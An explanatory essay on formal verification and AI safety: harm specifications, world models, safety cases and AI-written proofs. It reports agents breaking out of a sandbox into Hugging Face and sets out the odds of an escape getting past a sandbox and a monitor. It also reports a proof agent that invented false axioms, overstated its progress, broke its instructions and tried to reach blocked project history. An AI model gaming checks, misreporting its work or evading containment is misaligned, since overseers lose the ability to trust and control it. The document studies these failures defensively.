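Developers can start with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that AI hardware works only in one place or for a limited time. These properties would be useful, but they leave out most of what people mean by safety.

**Learned predicates.** At level 4, the specification might require "no injured people" in formal logic, with a neural network classifying people as injured or not. The proof would then guarantee only that the network never detects an injury. If the network misclassifies an injured person as asleep, the system still meets its specification.

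Developers can also try to learn the whole specification from people's behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit several goals. A driver who always stops at red lights may want to avoid accidents or only to avoid fines. More recordings of the same junction will not show which, and the difference matters at a junction without a camera.

**Distributions over specifications.** Developers can give weights to several definitions of harm. Suppose they give 60% to physical injury, 30% to a definition that adds serious distress, and 10% to one that adds anything the user later regrets. Advice that is certain to cause only regret then has a 10% chance of counting as harmful. If the limit is 1%, the system has to withhold that advice. People can regret almost any advice, so the system may say nothing at all. The method also doesn't protect against a kind of harm that all three definitions leave out.

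Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should aim for. Ordinary training does rely on proxies too, but a developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings doesn't usually claim to guarantee its safety.

### Dickson's objections

Even with a perfect definition of harm, proving a system safe would require a model of how harm comes about. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such models will not be possible soon for most of the important threats.

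Like Fetzer, he starts from the difference between symbols and physical machines. Before the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that bugs in the lander's software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

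Dickson then considers a machine that makes DNA to order. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to people, he thinks, a verifier would need to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body it starts from. Google's map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

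Misinformation looks even harder to model. A chatbot's developer can't know whether someone will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. A genuine photo can also mislead people when it appears out of context.

A reply posted with the essay calls some of this a straw man. It argues that nobody needs to simulate a body to build a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, because the machine only has to compare each order with a list. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the list doesn't cover new ones. In the paper that Dickson criticises, Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that can't make "certain pathogens", but they also want an AI system to verify that the risk of any harmful use of a sequence stays below a cautious limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal but has little force against the first.

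Dickson is less fair when he writes that most supporters expect guaranteed failure rates of 0%, because their definition also accepts an upper limit on the chance of failure. He would probably call such a limit an estimate, since it depends on a model, but he also points out that engineers rely on such estimates for bridges.

### Is the world too complex?

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection about complexity and give three replies.

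Their first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In the reservoir example, the chance of a storm was at most 1% a day, which limited the chance of an overflow within 30 days to 0.29%. Suppose the hydrologists now think there is a 10% chance that this is wrong and that storms have a daily chance of up to 5%. In that case, the limit is 29 × 5% × 5% = 7.25%. The combined limit is

0.9 × 0.29% + 0.1 × 7.25% ≈ 0.99%

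This is just below the permitted 1%. If the hydrologists had put the chance of being wrong at 11%, the system would have exceeded the limit. The arithmetic handles uncertainty correctly, but the result depends on the hydrologists' judgement.

The second reply is that an AI system can take control from people only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, it should also be predictable enough to build a good world model. However, a safety proof has to cover every plan, while the AI system needs only one that works and can choose the most predictable. The system's knowledge may also be encoded in a neural network in a form that no verifier can use.

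Their third reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

How much of the world the model has to cover depends on the property being verified. Cryptographers can prove that a code is secure, under certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. But a verifier that has to decide whether a new program could harm anyone may need to understand the program about as well as the AI system that wrote it.

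Dickson doubts that AI will help with the modelling in time. People have already spent millions of hours on problems such as simulating cells, and he doesn't expect adding many more workers of human ability to change much. But a thousand AI systems with the skill of human experts, running continuously, would do a million hours of work every six weeks. If Dickson is right, it will be because the work also needs measurements and experiments, which take time no matter how many experts there are.

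His last objection is that the owner of a DNA machine can't easily tell whether it is the machine that a proof describes, even though anyone can check the proof itself. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of telling. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to build devices that reveal any tampering. Until such devices exist, anyone who relies on a proof about a machine also has to trust the people who inspect the machine.

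### How long a guarantee lasts

A small error in the world model becomes more important the longer a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose that someone has proved that a system meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and that at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε. The chance that it is right at the first two is at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The system therefore meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

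(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this gives:

| Steps | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 86,400 | 0.0002 |

A system that takes one step per second completes 10,000 steps in under three hours and 86,400 in a day. After that many steps, the proof gives little assurance that the system is safe, though it may well remain safe for much longer, because an error in the model doesn't always cause harm.

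For a guarantee of 99% over a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence only by watching the model make correct predictions would take about 300 years. Physical laws can justify such confidence for some machines, but it is hard to imagine what could justify it for a model of human behaviour.

The formula also requires ε to hold in the situations the system encounters. An AI system that searches for plans that look good in the model may find exactly those the model gets wrong, like the system that always picked the one dangerous answer.

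### Safety cases

Most developers rely on tests, and some now want to combine these with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Such an argument doesn't need a formal definition of harm or a complete world model. Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to the most advanced AI systems, whose developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

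OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three parts:

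- **Alignment training.** Developers remove training tasks that reward cheating. They also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- **Containment.** They let partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it runs, and repair the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run. The developers keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

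These guidelines do not cover what happens after training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was using several layers of protection during training, internal use and public release. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the company learned from this not to depend on sandboxes alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

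Several layers are safer than one, but as with the two obstacle detectors, the benefit depends on whether they fail independently. A model that can find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of 100, and the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100. If the monitor misses one in 100 of the attempts that get past the sandbox, one run in a million ends in an escape that nobody notices. If it misses half of them, one run in 20,000 does. Developers have to justify such numbers in a safety case, just as they do in a world model.

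In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would greatly improve on present practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

Outsiders also have trouble checking this kind of evidence. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the leaders want to base these levels partly on how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's figures for this come from internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Dickson's complaint about proofs for machines that nobody can inspect applies here too.

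The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a "positive safety case" with quantitative guarantees, and allow both tests and theory as evidence. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as countries ban the sale of drugs without them. But nobody can model a patient's whole body, so the bounds for drugs come mainly from clinical trials. His comparison therefore supports careful testing as much as proof.

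Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also wants a mixture of approaches. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. This seems the most reasonable position for now. A proof that an AI system can't reach the internet could replace the weakest assumption in a safety case without requiring anyone to define harm.

### What would change people's minds

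A sceptic like Dickson should take notice if a guarantee held up outside a simulation. For example, developers could publish a world model for a household robot, with a proof that the robot has at most a 1% chance of breaking its specification in a day. They would then run the robot for 300 days in homes they hadn't seen, where it would also have to do useful work. If the guarantee is right, they should expect at most about three violations. Ten or more would happen only about once in a thousand experiments, and would be strong evidence that the world model is wrong.

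The specification for harmful advice needs a different test. One team would write a formal definition, and another would use the strongest available AI to look for answers that pass it but that a panel of doctors and other experts considers harmful. If the second team kept finding no such answers as the AI improved, the argument from Goodhart's law would be much weaker.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI should worry less about safety cases if developers could predict their own failures. A developer might state in advance how often a new model will get past each layer of protection, and let an independent team measure the actual rate. If the predictions held for several generations of models, including some that could recognise tests, there would be less need for a world model. If each generation failed in a way that its safety case did not cover, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the argument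 for a world model would be stronger, even though nobody yet knows how to write one for a chatbot.

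## What changes when AI writes the proofs

Nobody knows how to specify harmful advice, but people can specify what a compiler or an encryption library should do. The main obstacle to proving such software correct has been the effort required, which was about 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel. Language models can now write some such proofs in hours or weeks. This weakens the old arguments about when to look for a proof, but it doesn't settle who should write the specification.

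### The working loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for having a language model write verified code from a formal specification. Their loop is typical:

1. The model receives a specification and a file with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script looks for known tricks, such as a line that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove.
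4. A verifier or proof assistant checks the file.
5. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five times in all.

For division, a model might first write the loop with the guard r > b. The verifier reports that the postcondition may be false at the end, so the model changes the guard to r ≥ b. If it also left out the invariant a = q·b + r, the verifier rejects the second version too. The model then adds it, and the third version passes. The students who used KeY worked in much the same way.

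In these tests, the specification is fixed in advance. In everyday use, a model may also write the specification from a request in ordinary language. The checker can then verify only that the model's code meets the model's own specification.

### Scores on benchmarks

Bursuc and colleagues tested models in three languages: Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and Lean (a proof assistant). Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it.

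| Benchmark | Task | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original study | Restore missing invariants and hints in Dafny | 68% |
| DafnyBench, 2025 | The same | 89% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Write code and proof in Dafny | 82% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Write code and proof in Verus | 44% |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Write code and proof in Lean | 27% |
| VeriContest, 2026 | Prove theorems about programs in Lean | 100% |

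*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% Bursuc and colleagues give for the second DafnyBench result counts every problem that at least one model solved, and that the best single model reached about 89%.

DafnyBench tests after-the-fact verification, since the program already exists. Vericoding is closer to correct-by-construction development, because the model may change the code to make the proof easier.

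VeriContest is a benchmark of programming competition problems, and its makers had found that writing proofs was the bottleneck for leading models. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents have proved every theorem in it, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark's Verus proofs were public, but there were no existing Lean proofs of these theorems that the models could have memorized. The paper's team also verifies software for customers and doesn't yet know how much of this success will carry over to that work, where specifications have to be written from scratch.

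Proofs about short programs no longer seem to be a serious obstacle when the specifications are already written. But the table doesn't show that success in Lean rose from 27% to 100% in a year, because the benchmarks contain different problems.

### Following refinement rules

A language model can also derive a program step by step. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) describes a tool that explains the refinement rules to a model. The model picks a rule for the current specification and writes the code for that step. If a verifier rejects the step, the model gets a possible counterexample and tries again. After several failures, the tool returns to the previous step and has the model pick a different rule. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies stepwise refinement to chip designs.

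No published comparison seems to test both methods on the same problems. The closest figure for refinement comes from a study by Kodetzki and colleagues, in which the best model filled 79% of the holes in derivations whose rules and invariants a person had already chosen. A year earlier, models had written whole Dafny programs with their proofs for 82% of the vericoding problems. The tasks differ, but so far models have achieved more with less help when writing whole programs than when filling holes in derivations.

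The main advantage of refinement is that a failed proof points to one small step. That is less valuable when another attempt costs a dollar, though it may still matter for programs too large to rewrite after every failure.

### Two proofs about Signal's code

The messaging app Signal uses the curve25519-dalek library for some of its cryptography. The library's original developers report that three people spent five months verifying it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to write a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The proof covers the library but not the Signal protocol, which sets out how two phones exchange keys and messages.

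Sun and colleagues say the two efforts are not directly comparable. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked, and before the 11.4 hours began, people had supplied specifications for the library's public functions, a collection of basic arithmetic facts, and the order in which to prove things. The researchers had also tuned their system on this library. They still expect a large saving in human work. In a second test, the system took 15 minutes and $4.14 to verify an encryption routine that had no earlier proof, using a specification that people had written.

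In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the protocol itself, made with AlphaProof Code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs, and the whole process took four weeks. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved the code insecure.

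The proof covers the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for connecting it to the processor's instructions. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. That is about ten times the trusted base of Appel's group. The researchers also assumed that the basic cryptographic routines are secure, and Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* notes that the proof doesn't cover group chats.

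DeepMind calls this the first formal verification of the implementation of such a widely used protocol. But Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not reveal the cost, and that the researchers had a head start from earlier proofs about smaller parts of the code. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

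Other projects give a better idea of how much human work is left. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two people and many Claude agents verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The work took 102 days and 6,058 human prompts, or about 59 a day. Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, report that a proof about a tool for the programming language Move took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. This saved about four-fifths of the time, which is a lot but much less dramatic than half a day against five months.

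### Sixteen million lines of mathematics

The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. The start-up Axiom says its agents have formalised it in Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives the company's figures of roughly 7,654 pages and about 16 million lines of code, or about 2,100 lines per page.

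TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* describes a similar project by Anthropic, whose agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A reader only has to check the statement of one short theorem and the definitions it uses to know what the Fermat proof establishes. The Stacks Project contains many theorems, and Lean can't check whether each translated statement means the same as the original. If a mathematician took half an hour to compare a page with its translation, comparing every page would take about two working years.

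Mathematicians have at least been reading and correcting the original pages for two decades, the kind of scrutiny De Millo and colleagues thought programs would never get. A new program's specification usually starts with no readers.

Axiom wants its library to help agents write verified software too, and investors valued the company at $1.6 billion in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, also names the start-ups Logical Intelligence and &Truth. Clark Barrett co-founded &Truth and is one of the researchers behind CryptoProver, so he has a commercial interest in CryptoProver's success. But the CryptoProver team has published its code and its failures, which makes its claims easier to check than Axiom's.

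### Invented axioms

The most instructive of these failures came from an early version of CryptoProver. It reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library, but an audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms (statements the verifier accepts without proof) that the agent had invented. Ten of the 11 were false. One stated that any bytes are the correct compressed form of any point on a curve. With that axiom, an agent can "prove" that a compression routine returning random bytes is correct. Another five proofs passed on their own but broke other parts of the library.

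The agent's instructions had prohibited both. In 451 rounds, the only rule it never broke was the ban on changing the specification it was proving, which a program enforced. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for the other tricks they knew about. Without these checks and the rest of CryptoProver, the same model claimed to have finished while seven errors remained. It also tried 38 times to search the project's history, which might have contained an earlier proof, but the researchers had blocked access.

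*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), in which agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof, likewise reports that models still try to "cheat". Small proof checkers were designed to check proofs from untrusted sources like these, but an agent working inside a project can change many things besides the proof. Sun and colleagues admit that their checks may miss a trick nobody has thought of.

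### Specifications that say too little

If a specification is wrong, an AI agent can satisfy it with faulty code without cheating. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their benchmark that a trivial program could satisfy. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK and proved it correct, but some defects survived. One was an ordering error in the derivation of a cryptographic key, and the code still passed every proof obligation.

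*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what users mean and what their programs do the "intent gap". Suppose a user asks a model to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], or [1, 3, 4] if the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once. A model can write a specification for either result and prove that its program meets it, but only the user knows which result is right.

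Experts can also miss mistakes. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

An automatic test can catch a specification that is too weak. It takes an example with a known answer, changes the answer, and checks whether the specification rejects the change. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3, but the specification also accepts just 2, or nothing, so it is too weak. The test works only if somebody has supplied correct answers, and Lahiri acknowledges that the user is the only final authority on them.

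He therefore wants tools to ask users the right questions. His group's TiCoder generates several programs for the same request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The problems were small, and asking good questions about a whole operating system would be much harder. Still, most people can tell whether an output looks right, even though few can read a formula with quantifiers. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* finds that beginners who let AI write specifications get poor results, although the same newsletter had earlier called AI a great help to experts.

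AI-written specifications may give a false sense of security, as June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn, because a model can make the same mistake in the specification as in the code. For example, suppose a model writes a calendar program that numbers the days of the week from 0 to 6 and calculates the weekday as the remainder when the day's number is divided by 7. Many programming languages round the quotient towards zero, so day −3 gives the remainder −3 instead of 4. If the model assumes this rule in both the code and the specification, the proof succeeds even though the program returns a weekday that doesn't exist. Someone who wrote the specification separately would be more likely to require a number from 0 to 6.

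Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* reports a similar worry from DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri. He doesn't want AI to both set the goals and write the proofs, because it would then be taking exams it had written itself.

### Flaws in the checkers

A proof assistant's kernel is small, but it is still a program and can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in arithmetic. Mereja gives no details, so it is unclear how serious the bug was.

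Such bugs used to be mostly harmless, for much the same reason as Hoare's rare errors. A mathematician who is honestly trying to prove a theorem is unlikely to stumble on a strange argument that a faulty kernel wrongly accepts. But an agent that makes thousands of attempts, and counts as successful whenever the checker accepts one, may find it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* states the general point in its title.

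The best protection is to check the same proof with several independent programs, which de Bruijn's criterion already allows. If two checkers have different bugs, one can reject a false proof that the other accepts. Lean FRO lists a public benchmark for such checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena.

Agents can also help shrink the trusted base. Verus relies on z3, a large SMT solver that its users have to trust. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built small, verified checkers for the certificates that solvers produce. Verus users no longer had to trust z3 for the Rust libraries tested, though they still had to trust kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications.

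### What is left of the old choice

The case for correct-by-construction development was largely that it saved human effort. AI agents have now verified existing code in curve25519-dalek, Signal's compiled library and xv6. They can reconstruct invariants easily enough that discarding them is a less serious mistake than it was, so AI helps after-the-fact verification most.

Proofs may also become easier to maintain. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a seven-year-old SPARK proof that the latest prover no longer accepted, although the code was still correct. Ochem had put off the repair because it would have taken several days, and then gave it to an agent. He works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, so this is a vendor's anecdote. But one of the main objections of De Millo and colleagues was that proofs break with every change, and agents can do much of the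 tedious work of repairing them.

For new software, the distinction between correct-by-construction development and after-the-fact verification mostly disappears. A model may write some code, fail to prove it correct, change the code to suit the proof, add an invariant and try again, which doesn't fit either approach well.

But I think one part of Dijkstra's advice, to start from the specification, becomes more important. A model that writes a specification from a faulty program may turn the bug into a requirement. When proofs took a lot of work, people had plenty of time to notice such a mistake along the way, but an agent can finish the proof before anyone has read the specification.

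### Verified software is not verified AI

These results all support the claim that AI can write verified software, at least when people supply or carefully review the specifications, but they don't show that the AI itself is verified. The model that proved curve25519-dalek correct is a neural network, and nobody has proved what it will do in its next session. An earlier CryptoProver agent invented false axioms, but an unreliable agent can still produce a reliable library if the checks are good enough.

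Verified software can still make AI systems safer from the outside. For example, AI agents could help prove that a sandbox has no way out, much as the seL4 kernel kept DARPA's attackers away from the flight controls. ARIA's programme has moved in this direction. Such a proof would cover everything the AI system might try through the software, but not what it tells its users.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* also suggests using its checkers to reward coding agents during training, so that the agents cannot earn a reward by exploiting a bug in a solver. This could make agents better at writing correct programs, but it would still be ordinary training, which proves nothing about the weights it produces. A company that gave such an agent access to its database would need some other reason to believe that the agent won't delete the data.
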